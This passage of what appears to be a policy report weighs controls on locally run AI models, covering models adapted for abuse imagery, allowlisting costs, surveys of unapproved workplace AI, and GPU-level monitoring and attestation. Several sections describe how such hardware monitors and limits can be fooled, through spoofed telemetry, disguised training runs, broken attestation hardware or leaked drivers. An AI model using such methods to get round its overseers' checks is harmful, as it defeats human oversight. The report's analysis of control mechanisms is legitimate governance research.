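The argument about purpose is much weaker for a model whose only use is criminal. The case for selective blocking is strongest for image models that some offenders adapt specifically to make sexual abuse images of children. No private user has a legitimate reason to own one, so a device that recognised such a model could block it without information about the user's purpose.

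The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the internet, counted 202 of these models on a single dark web forum in December 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Some imitate the appearance of identified victims.

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of weights should count.

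The offence did not take effect when the Act became law on April 29, 2026. Only certain provisions came into force on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. In late August the government's online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning that the offence was not yet in force. The law takes a similar approach to tools that make fake intimate images of people, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on those new offences in October.

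The wording of section 72 avoids much of the difficulty with general-purpose models. The government's factsheet says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets offenders who optimise models for making abuse images. The offence would presumably not cover an ordinary image generator that someone could misuse in this way, since nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

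But a device can't apply this legal test by itself, because it has only the file. A court can look at an offender's messages, or at how a seller advertised the model, to establish what it was made for. Someone with legal permission would have to examine each model first and add it to a list, much as the police do with images. AISI says the new legislation will let authorised organisations test, under strict conditions, whether AI models can produce this material. They might be able to help compile a list, although the government's stated reason for the testing is to improve safeguards.

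False alarms would be extremely rare with a list of exact hashes. Most of the people wrongly blocked would be investigators and authorised testers, who are few enough to exempt individually. A match would not prove that the user had committed the offence, because the Act protects people who were sent the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or who had no cause to suspect what it was. A person should therefore review each match before anyone calls the police, but the device should still block the model.

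The list would still miss many models. IWF reports that many of these models are small add-on files that change what an ordinary image model produces. It says they are exceptionally difficult to detect because they work offline and people can share them privately. Some reproduce one particular child's likeness, so a file may exist on only a few computers and never reach anyone compiling a list. Blocking the underlying image model would stop the add-on from working, but it would also block every artist and hobbyist who uses that model lawfully.

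Countries have also not agreed on what belongs on the list. IWF says that no US federal law explicitly bans these generators, and that the European Union is still negotiating a directive that could ban them. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes an October 2026 decision by a US appeals court that the constitution protects private possession of AI-generated abuse images at home if they depict no real person and never leave the house. The ruling covers images, not the models that make them, and the judge invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it. For now, a file that would be criminal to own in Britain once section 72 is in force may be lawful in parts of the United States.

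## What do the controls cost users and organisations?

A device cannot reliably distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, so a control has to block widely to catch much misuse, and most of the people it interrupts mean no harm. Published accounts of allowlisting suggest that ordinary office staff lose about an hour when blocking starts. Developers and researchers keep losing time afterwards unless administrators make special arrangements for them, which weaken the control.

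### One company's rollout

Praetorian, a security company whose engineers write hacking tools for client work, published one of the few first-hand accounts with numbers, *Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote (Part 1 of 2)*. It chose Santa, a Google tool that checks each program on a Mac before that program runs, and Upvote, a server through which staff can approve software themselves.

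The company first studied how a small group of staff worked. It put every workstation in audit mode, which Santa calls monitor mode, and approved programs that people were already using. According to Praetorian's *Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote (Part 2 of 2)*, it switched each computer to blocking only after its user had completed training.

Santa interrupted work most often at the start. In the first study, a user might have to approve 20 or 30 programs. As more people joined, the number fell below five, and many non-technical staff saw no requests, presumably because the company had already approved the programs they used. In a survey after the rollout, most users said they had approved one or two apps and were working normally again in under an hour.

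If a company with 10,000 staff lost one hour per person, the total would be about five and a half years of one person's work. This is a modest one-off loss of time for protection against malware. But Praetorian also lost enough productivity in the first couple of days that managers had to approve the loss. The company doesn't say how many people answered its survey, and its staff are probably more patient with security software than most because they work in security.

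The rollout had some benefits. Staff found programs on their computers that they no longer used, and the company got an inventory of its software.

### Exceptions by vote at Google

Google faced the same problem on a much larger scale. It had nearly a quarter of a million computers (Mackness and Lucas, 2017, *Fleet management at scale*), and its Mac team alone managed nearly a hundred thousand assets (Caviness, 2018, *Managing Macs at Google Scale*). A central office could hardly have reviewed every program that so many people wanted to run.

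*Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* (Suh and Saltonstall, 2021) describes how Google passed most of this work to its staff. When Santa blocks an unknown program, the user sees an analysis from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and can vote to allow it. Once enough colleagues have also voted for the program, only those who voted for it can run it. It becomes available to everyone when it reaches a second, much higher threshold. If any voter flags it as malware, voting stops until an administrator reviews it.

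Administrators still approve much of the software themselves, partly through publisher rules. Slides from a 2024 talk at MacSysAdmin, a conference for Mac administrators, suggest that administrators should approve 80% of software during audit mode and leave 20% to votes.

A Google user originally had to wait up to ten minutes after a successful vote, because Santa checked for new rules only at intervals. Google later cut this to seconds by sending the new rule straight to the device. The difference matters when people ask for exceptions often:

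time lost = people × blocks per person × wait per block

Suppose that 500 developers each run into two blocks a week for 48 weeks, or 48,000 blocks a year. These numbers are illustrative.

| Wait per block | Hours lost in a year |
|---|---:|
| 10 seconds | 133 |
| 10 minutes | 8,000 |
| 2 hours | 96,000 |

The last row would equal the working time of more than fifty people. This overstates the loss, because people do other things while they wait. But the first row leaves out the time spent collecting votes, which could be long for a researcher who needs a program that nobody else in the company has heard of.

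Suh and Saltonstall, who both worked for Google, don't report how many exceptions staff request or how long the voting takes. Upvote runs on App Engine, a paid Google cloud service. Google said it would publish no further updates to Upvote's code, so a company that adopts the public version has to maintain the code itself.

### Why developers and researchers pay most

Allowlists block developers more often than someone like an accountant, who may use the same ten programs all year. Developers make new programs every day, because compiling source code (turning it into a program) produces a new file that is not on any allowlist. Someone who compiles 20 times a day would be blocked 20 times.

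Google found two ways to reduce the burden on developers. An administrator can mark a compiler as trusted, and Santa then allows whatever that compiler produces, but only on the machine that produced it. North Pole Security, which now maintains Santa and sells a management console for it, says that such approvals last six months. Developers can also ask to leave blocking mode. If Google agrees, their computers block only programs that the company has specifically banned.

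Researchers have a different problem because they try many unfamiliar tools and keep few. After the rollout at Praetorian, staff began running one-off tools in temporary virtual machines, which are simulated computers they could delete afterwards.

These arrangements make sense against malware but are poorly suited to controlling AI models, because exempting developers and researchers exempts many of the people most likely to run a local model. A company that refuses to exempt them will slow down some of its highest-paid employees.

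### What staff do when security gets in the way

Research on older security rules gives some idea of how people respond. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policy. Their decisions depended on the personal burden of complying and on what they thought they and the company gained from it. The paper proposes that organisations treat willingness to comply as a limited budget that they can spend.

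People have limited patience for security tasks, and every task draws on it. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the research, the perceived load accumulates from one task to the next, and the burden a user perceives matters more than the burden anyone could measure. A ban on local models therefore uses up some of the patience that staff also need for passwords, encryption and software updates. A company could successfully enforce the ban and find that staff have become more careless about another security task.

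*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at one multinational company. It uses "shadow security" to mean the measures that staff devise themselves when they think they cannot follow the official ones. Most of the interviewees were not careless, as 108 said they took active steps to protect the information they handled.

Even so, 53 of them described security measures that had blocked their main work, and 43 had turned to unofficial practices in response. Slow technical support had led 38 to find their own solutions, and 13 mentioned staff using colleagues' accounts because getting their own access took too long. One new team member waited about four months for access and left shortly afterwards. Another employee carried two company laptops, a locked one for everyday work and an unlocked one for installing software.

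The counts are not reliable estimates for the whole company. Participants volunteered through a staff newsletter, so people with complaints may have been more likely to come forward. But the interviewers did not press anyone to admit to breaking rules, and some who had broken them may have kept quiet.

The two laptops show why counting controlled devices can be misleading. The company had an unlocked laptop in its fleet because it had locked the other one too tightly for the employee to do their job. An employee in that position who wanted to run a model would presumably use the unlocked one.

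### Surveys of unapproved AI use

Recent surveys find that many people use AI at work without permission. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, reports an April 2026 survey of 1,250 office workers at large companies in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US. Wakefield Research ran it for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT systems. Among those who had used AI, 66% had used it at work while believing that company policy forbade it. To avoid being refused, 39% of respondents preferred to tell nobody about their use.

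The survey excluded people in IT and technology roles, who are probably the most likely to run a model on their own laptop. Its examples of AI tools are hosted ones such as ChatGPT.

Other surveys cover different topics. Dynamic Business describes one by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. HCAMag reports on one by the computer maker Lenovo in *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* and one by Resume Now, a careers site, in *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. The security company BlackFog paid for another. Rowe describes its sample in *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’*, and TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) gives more of its results.

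| Sponsor | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, early 2026 | 88% of employees with company AI tools also use personal ones for work |
| Resume Now | 1,020 employees, May 2026 | 76% have used AI tools they found themselves |
| BlackFog | 2,000 people in the UK and US, November 2025 | 63% find AI use without IT oversight acceptable if no approved option exists |
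| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of larger organisations in 12 countries, winter 2025–26 | Up to a third use AI without IT oversight |

Some personal tools are allowed at work, which may explain part of the gap between Gartner's 88% and Lenovo's third. Some of the sponsors also benefit from a high number. BlackFog sells protection against data theft, and PagerDuty ends its article by advising executives to move staff onto "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale".

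Verizon's 2026 DBIR found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). That figure includes people who had permission, but Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), announced that employees' use of unapproved AI had tripled to 45%.

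Managers may be the most likely to use unapproved AI tools. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey of more than 1,000 US employees by Cybernews, a security news site, in which 59% used such tools. Among executives and senior managers, 93% did. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders than to everyone else. Staff who believe this have less reason to put up with a control on their own laptop.

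None of these surveys counts local models. The nearest figure is from Jeffrey Morgan (2026), Ollama's chief executive, who wrote in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama installed on desktops. A company would presumably count if a single employee had installed it, with or without permission, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people run models or how many break a rule by doing so.

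### Do bans push people onto their own devices?

Many people who write about workplace AI think that restrictions push staff towards tools and devices their employer doesn't control. Van der Meulen, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, said that staff who lose access to AI tools will turn to personal devices and unsanctioned accounts. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, considers a blanket ban unlikely to work on its own. Praetorian worried during its rollout that too much friction would lead staff to work on private computers.

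There is more agreement than evidence that bans push staff to use AI on their own devices. Technology Decisions' *Majority of office workers use AI at work despite policies* reports that 44% of Australian respondents had used a personal device to complete work tasks with AI, and that 44% had used AI to get around the limits of approved tools. These people may have used their own devices because of a ban or for convenience. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same staff before and after a ban, or compare similar companies with and without one. Nobody seems to have published such a study for either hosted tools or local models.

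If the claim is right, displacement reduces the amount of misuse that a control prevents and also weakens the company's protection of its data. An employee who summarises a contract with a local model on a work laptop keeps the contract on a device that the company can encrypt and erase. The company loses that protection if the employee uses a home computer or a personal ChatGPT account instead.

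Some companies try to close this route while offering an alternative. American Banker's *Rise of 'shadow AI' presents dilemmas for tech leaders* reports that the US bank Zions blocks ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on company devices. The bank also stops staff from pasting sensitive information into outside AI tools, even on personal devices, and gives them separate test environments for experimenting with models.

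### What people lose without local models

How much users lose depends on whether something else can do the same job. Kandakatla writes in the VentureBeat post that a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory can often run compressed models of about 70 billion weights at usable speed. If a company blocks local models, a person with such a laptop loses a fairly capable assistant, and someone with an ordinary laptop loses a weaker one.

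Privacy is the most common argument for local models. Morgan points out that some hosted services charge less in return for the right to train on customers' data, and that others promise not to train on it but may keep it for days. A local model avoids both problems because the data stays on the user's machine. But a company can also get much of this privacy by running an open-weight model on its own servers, or by paying a provider that stores nothing, as Morgan acknowledges. Blocking local models on laptops would therefore reduce privacy less for a large company than for a freelance lawyer or journalist, who may have no server and little power to negotiate with a provider.

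Organisations that can't run open-weight models on their own devices could also keep some of the cost savings by using hosted ones. Morgan describes a financial technology company that spent 60% of its annual budget with a leading AI provider in three months. The company moved most of its engineering work to open-weight models and cut its token costs by 30% within two weeks. Hosting companies usually charge by the token, so at least some of these models probably ran on a host's servers, where a control on laptops would not have affected them.

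A hosted model can't replace a local one for people who work offline, such as an engineer on a ship without a connection or the East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on their phones. A company can grant the engineer an exception, but a rule that covered everybody's devices would also need some way to grant exceptions to the farmers.

The controls also hinder defensive security work. Professional testers often handle clients' unpublished code and lists of unfixed flaws. Contracts may forbid them to send this material to an outside provider, so they may need to run models on their own machines. Praetorian's engineers already needed an allowlist that permitted hacking tools, and a similar firm would have similar reasons to ask for an exception for models.

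Morgan's company depends on people running open-weight models, and the customer figures come from the company itself. Sellers of endpoint controls have the opposite interest and tend to stress the dangers. Maor (2026) takes a middle position in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, accepting that cost, privacy and control drive adoption but warning that many organisations don't address the risks.

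### Monitoring and mass failure

Control software has to observe what people run in order to decide what to allow, so its records can reveal more than policy breaches. A log of the programs run on a laptop might include an app for managing a health condition, or show that someone works at two in the morning.

The newest tools collect more than lists. North Pole Security's *Santa 2026.5* introduced a trial feature that lets an administrator remotely retrieve a copy of a program from someone's computer. The vendor's *Announcing Santa & Workshop 2026.6* added a feature that turns records from staff computers into alerts in near real time. Both features are useful for investigating malware, but they are more intrusive when a company is looking for a tool that an employee chose, particularly if they chose it for privacy.

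Reading people's requests to judge their purpose would be much more intrusive than blocking an installer, and many employees would probably object to it more.

The software can also break the devices it is meant to protect. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update for its monitoring software that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Many of the computers could not restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

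Although the fault did not involve AI models, software that blocks models needs similar power over a computer and gets its updates in a similar way. The more devices that depend on one product, the more a single mistake can disable. A government that required the same control on every laptop would increase this risk.

Releasing updates in stages reduces the danger. Slides by North Pole Security show a release that goes to 1% of devices first, then 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of them. In a fleet of 10,000 computers, a fault noticed at the first stage affects 100. Staged releases are slower, however, and security teams also want speed. Suh and Saltonstall see an advantage in a malware ban reaching Google's whole fleet within minutes, but a mistaken ban on a program that everyone needs would spread just as quickly.

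### Can approved models and quick exceptions lower the cost?

Supporters of endpoint controls reply that most of these problems come from running the controls badly. Kandakatla argues that people turn to unapproved AI because the approved tools are too restrictive, too generic or too slow to get. A catalogue of approved local models would preserve privacy and offline use, and quick exceptions would help people whose work needs something else. Experience at Praetorian and Google supports the case for quick exceptions, at least for ordinary software.

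Approved tools may not be enough to stop people from using others. Gartner found that 88% of employees who had company AI tools also used personal ones, mainly to save time. Approved tools may still reduce personal use, because people without them might use personal tools even more. But a company that publishes a catalogue of models should not expect staff to use only those models.

Quick exceptions have a more serious drawback when the aim is to prevent misuse, because the people voting on a model runtime are the ones who want to use it. Upvote works against malware because users usually didn't mean to run it and have good reason to vote against it. VirusTotal's analysis would presumably find nothing wrong with Ollama, and a team of developers could approve it within hours.

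An administrator could ban runtimes outright, but a developer with a good reason to use one would then have to wait for a person to review the request, which brings back the delay that voting removed. A company might accept that delay for runtimes alone and leave other software to the vote. The reviewer would still know only what each employee said the model was for.

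## Could the graphics chip enforce the rule?

Employers can control the laptops they manage, but not a hacker's own computer or a server the hacker rents. A rule built into the graphics chip (GPU) could apply to those machines too, because one company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips that run AI models. No such rule exists for AI models yet, but people have proposed some, and researchers have studied in the laboratory how to tell what a chip is doing. A close precedent is Nvidia's attempt in 2021 to stop people from mining cryptocurrency on its gaming cards.

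### A safety certificate for every model

A forum post from August 2026, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that GPUs refuse to load a model's weights unless the model has a certificate showing that it meets a safety standard. The author's main worry is cyberattacks by people using open-weight models. The post presents the check as one more safeguard, not a complete solution.

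The idea is based on website certificates. An organisation such as Let's Encrypt issues a certificate to a website, and the visitor's browser uses it to set up an encrypted connection. Websites get certificates because they want visitors, and the author argues that AI developers would get them because their models need GPUs.

But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the web address, which software can do in seconds. Even a fraudulent shop can get a certificate. A model's certificate would have to show that the model is safe. Also, someone visiting their bank's website wants the browser to reject an impostor, whereas someone who has downloaded a banned model wants the GPU to run it.

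The author leaves open who would issue the certificates and how they would judge safety, and acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to determine that a model is safe. The author suggests instead certifying that the weights are exactly those the developer published. This check would be much easier, but it assumes that developers build in decent safeguards and that the danger comes from people who retrain models to remove them. Those safeguards are weak, so an attacker could do a lot of harm with a certified original.

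The substitute would also block harmless modified models, as the author recognises. A compressed copy counts as modified, and many people can only fit a model on their laptop by compressing it. Unless developers published certified versions in every useful size, the rule would mostly stop ordinary private use.

To spare researchers and hobbyists, the author suggests requiring certificates only for very capable models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The GPU would then have to determine how capable an uncertified model is, which is hard to do from a modified file alone. A limit based on the number of weights would be simple to apply, but it would miss the small models that people use to make abusive images.

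A rule covering only the most capable models would also apply mainly in data centres, because those models are too large for home computers. It could stop an attacker who rents data-centre chips, which no control on office laptops can do, but it would hardly affect what people do with their own laptops.

The proposal is to put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software for running calculations on its GPUs. New GPUs generally need recent versions of CUDA, so a check added now would cover future chips. Owners of older GPUs could still run large models, though less efficiently. The check would not cover other companies' chips or a computer's main processor, which can also run small models. One reader replied that it would be better to build the check into the chip itself, much as Apple's phones run only software that Apple has signed.

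### How attestation works

The reader's suggestion relies on attestation, a cryptographic proof, made by hardware, of what software a device is running. Suppose a hospital wants to process patient records on a rented server, but only if the server is running approved software. In outline, the check works like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate that lets other people verify the key's signatures.
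2. As the server starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and stores the hashes where later software cannot change them.
3. The hospital sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. The hospital verifies the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with its list of approved software. If they match, it sends the records.

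The random number stops the server from sending an old answer that it recorded before somebody changed the software.

If the check succeeds, the hospital knows that a genuine chip started with the approved software, but not whether that software has security flaws or what anyone will do with it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that GPU attestation does not reveal how people use the hardware. If the approved software is a general-purpose runtime, its hash does not show which model it loaded. The runtime could also hash the weights, and the proof would then identify the model but not the user's request.

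Attestation also doesn't block anything by itself. The hospital can withhold its records if the check fails, but a person running a downloaded model at home already has the weights and needs nothing from anyone else. Attestation is therefore not enough for the certificate proposal, which requires the chip to block the model even when the chip is offline.

Attestation works best when the person asking for the proof benefits from it. The same reader mentions Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models on Nvidia GPUs and uses attestation to assure customers that it cannot read their conversations. With a safety certificate, however, the chip's owner may want the check to fail, and has physical access to the chip. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected hardware that attestation depends on, sometimes cheaply.

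The certificate proposal comes with a prototype built on AMD's version of this hardware. It treats economic incentives and agreement within the industry as bigger open questions than technical feasibility.

### Governing chips instead of restricting release

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the fullest policy argument for using hardware. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that governments should let developers publish weights and put the safeguards in the chips.

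Part of the argument is about fairness. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 have any with GPUs. Countries that cannot train their own models can still download open-weight ones and adapt them to run on ordinary servers. Gomes expects that if governments restricted these models without offering a supervised alternative, people would get them through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western rules, all of which would leave fewer people able to oversee their use.

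Chips are also easier for governments to control than weights. The US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed, largely because people can copy code. Weights are just as easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and a few companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones.

Gomes mainly has in mind a mechanism called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks and enforces rules on how the owner uses the chip. According to the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), its purpose is to verify international agreements on advanced AI without exposing private information. Anyone could inspect the design, which would have to resist tampering even by governments.

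Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. The most capable models would run only as verified copies, so that nobody could duplicate them without permission. Chips would also have to report regularly to a licensing authority or lose some of their capability.

These rules would do little about local misuse. The training records and regular reports would not stop anyone from running a downloaded model. The rule on copies might, but it is hard to reconcile with open weights, because people would need permission to copy models that anyone can now download and run. Gomes also lists a limit on how much unverified computing a chip can do, as a defence against large-scale misuse such as hacking. This would affect local models more directly, but it would restrict people based on how much computing they do, regardless of its purpose.

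Some of the evidence also counts against the proposal. Gomes argues that restrictions push activity out of sight, citing a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. But those restrictions were on chips, which are supposed to be easier to control than weights. Buyers who smuggled chips past export controls might also smuggle chips that lack the new safeguards. The paper accepts that smuggling remains a risk and suggests tracking who owns each chip.

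Older chips are a bigger problem. Gomes concedes that data-centre chips already in use will keep working for years without the new mechanisms, but argues that this doesn't defeat the proposal, because countries phased out leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals gradually, by setting stricter rules for new production. That approach makes sense for pollution because each source removed reduces the total harm, but it is less convincing for misuse by a few determined people, who need only one old chip each.

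Devices that are often offline need a different arrangement. A chip could store a licence that the owner renews periodically, check it locally, and slow down or shut off if the licence expired. This could work for a military base that arranges its own renewals. But an engineer at sea or a farmer without a signal could lose the use of a harmless model on a personal device because they could not renew in time.

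A government that can restrict chips for safety reasons could also use the power to watch legitimate research, hurt a company's competitors or deny computing to its opponents. To prevent such abuse, Gomes would require several parties to approve any restriction, as with the codes that control some nuclear weapons. Auditors would have access to tamper-evident logs, rules would expire unless renewed, and civil society groups would have formal seats in the oversight body. These protections depend on institutions that do not exist yet, and a government that wanted to abuse the system could refuse to join them while the mechanism remained in the chips.

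### Telling what a chip is doing

Instead of checking a certificate, a chip could restrict certain kinds of work. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed four ways for a chip to slow AI work while it runs, for example by delaying its access to data. They aim to limit AI systems whose intentions people cannot control, without having to switch off the whole chip. But using these methods against misuse would require the chip or its supervisor to determine when to apply them.

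The best results on recognising what a chip is doing come from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Rahman and Tajdari wanted to know whether a regulator could detect someone secretly training a model. Nvidia GPUs already report nine basic measurements, including power use, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier to identify the training runs from these readings.

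It was right 98.2% of the time, using 30 seconds of readings for each decision. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chip, and the readings contain no model weights or user data.

The researchers also tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised AI training as other work, then retrained the classifier on those disguises. It detected every type of disguise it had been retrained on. On new types, its accuracy averaged 95.2%, excluding attacks designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version. On those attacks, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

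Training is hard to hide because it uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. After the model processes the text, the chip also has to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing itself.

This is also why the result doesn't carry over to endpoint controls. People who misuse a downloaded model are usually running it, not training it, so there is no extra energy use to detect. The 98.2% measures how well the classifier separates training from everything else, including inference. A control on a laptop would have to separate inference from games, video calls and photo editing. The classifier's design includes a first step that separates AI from other work, but Rahman and Tajdari's examples of other work do not include video games, probably the most common heavy use of a home GPU.

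The tests included a laptop GPU, and the classifier could detect training on it. But the researchers included consumer chips to see how well the method generalised, and they note that proposals for AI governance mostly leave such chips out.

False alarms would also matter more on laptops. The classifier wrongly reported training in 3.06% of the half-minute periods that contained none. At that rate, an innocent user would set off about 29 false alarms in eight hours of use, which is 960 periods. This is only an illustration, because the rate on ordinary laptops could differ, and a supervisor could reduce false alarms by accepting more missed cases. A data centre with a few thousand chips and staff to investigate could perhaps handle such a rate, but a system covering millions of homes could not.

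Finally, the method works only if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that when the chip's owner is the suspect, the hardware would have to protect the readings from tampering, sign them on their way to the supervisor, and prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Otherwise the owner could supply false readings.

### When nobody trusts the computer

Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't need trustworthy readings. Their supervisor sends the GPU a task over the network and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer arrives late.

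They built four kinds of task, each of which puts a load on a different part of the chip:

| Task | What makes the answer late | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a number that solves a puzzle | Other work using the chip's memory or general-purpose circuits | More power, slower models |
| Do a long calculation that must run in sequence | Other work using the general-purpose circuits | More power, slower models |
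| Multiply large tables of numbers | AI work using the circuits designed for this | More power, slower models |
| Use a large block of data that should be in the chip's memory | Something else has pushed the data out | Little power or speed, but much of the memory |

In the memory test, the researchers stored 60 gigabytes of data on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The answer took over a third of a second longer when the data had left the chip's memory. Running a model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the data out and caused a noticeable delay.

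Unlike the training classifier, these tests detected inference. Even a model of about one billion weights delayed the answer to the puzzle somewhat, and one with seven billion delayed it more. But a late answer shows only that the chip is busy, and a demanding game would presumably cause a delay too. The researchers did not set a threshold for how late an answer must be to count as suspicious, so they report no rates for false alarms or missed cases.

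The drawbacks would be harder to accept on a laptop. Three of the tests keep the chip busy and slow down whatever the user is doing. The memory test avoids this but has to fill most of the chip's memory, and the laptop GPU in Rahman and Tajdari's study had only six gigabytes. All four need a network connection to the supervisor, while a downloaded model works without one. A company that rents out GPUs could make the tests a condition of the contract, but there is no similar contract with someone who bought a gaming laptop three years ago.

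### Would Nvidia agree?

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected proposals for built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely, arguing that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to provide encryption that officials could unlock. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence made people trust the technology less.

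The company had commercial reasons to say so. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives the week before over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips, while US policymakers were considering tracking requirements. Nvidia objects most strongly to secret or remote controls, and a certificate check that every buyer knew about would be neither secret nor remote. But Nvidia also opposes permanent controls that the user cannot turn off, and a check that the user could turn off would be useless against misuse.

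Supporters of chip controls think self-interest could change the company's mind. Gomes argues that manufacturers would prefer a single international standard to many conflicting national and state laws, and that governments could offer easier export terms for chips with certified safeguards. In an earlier forum proposal, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, porby (2023) suggests that Nvidia might accept even burdensome rules if they made it harder for others to compete, and points out that Nvidia already uses its driver licence terms to steer data-centre customers towards more expensive products. That proposal was aimed at very large collections of chips, and porby concedes that it could not indefinitely resist an extremely capable owner.

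### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already restricted what people could do with its consumer cards, for its own reasons. In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people whose computers solved puzzles. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the software for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, and that Nvidia would sell miners a separate range of products.

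According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, an Nvidia representative had said that the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software would check one another to stop users from removing the mining limit.

The RTX 3060's limit on cryptocurrency mining mostly failed within three weeks of the card's launch because of Nvidia's own mistake. The company released a test driver without most of the limit, though some checks still worked, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021). The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which did not expire.

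In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to three more types of card, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The extension applied only to newly made cards, so those that people already owned kept their full speed. A year later, the mining software company NiceHash said its program could fully remove the limit on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

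In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining, so the limit now served little purpose. Nvidia removed it the next month in a new driver, whose release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported a test in which a card mining a close relative of Ethereum went from 75 million attempts a second on the old driver to over 103 million on the new one. PC Gamer judged that miners could already bypass most or all of the limit by then, and that it had never slowed the mining of some other currencies.

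The precedent is discouraging because Nvidia's task was easier than enforcing a rule on AI models would be. Nvidia had to detect one well-known calculation that ran for hours at a time, and it controlled the chip, the driver and the card's built-in software. It also needed only to make mining less profitable, so even an imperfect limit could do some good while it lasted. A safeguard against serious misuse has to stop particular people, and halving a model's speed would usually only make them wait longer.

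A check built into new chips could be stronger than Nvidia's limit, and the company might put more effort into a legal obligation than into a sales policy. But the miners were motivated only by money, about $5 a day in profit for each unrestricted RTX 3060, whereas a certificate rule that also blocked harmless modified models would give researchers, hobbyists and privacy-minded users a reason to want it removed. If one of them wrote software to remove it, criminals could use that software too.

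## What happened when misuse controls were put on consumer devices?

Most privately owned phones and computers have no administrator except their owner, but the companies that make them still have a lot of influence over what they run. Apple has let iPhones run only approved apps since 2008, and Google and Microsoft have added looser restrictions to Android phones and Windows computers. These controls mostly protect owners from malware. Controls that stop owners from doing something they want to do have a much poorer record. Apple and the Chinese government each dropped such a control before it reached most homes, and new American rules against 3D-printed guns may never take effect. The main exception is the control in copiers and image software that detects banknotes.

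### The iPhone's allowlist

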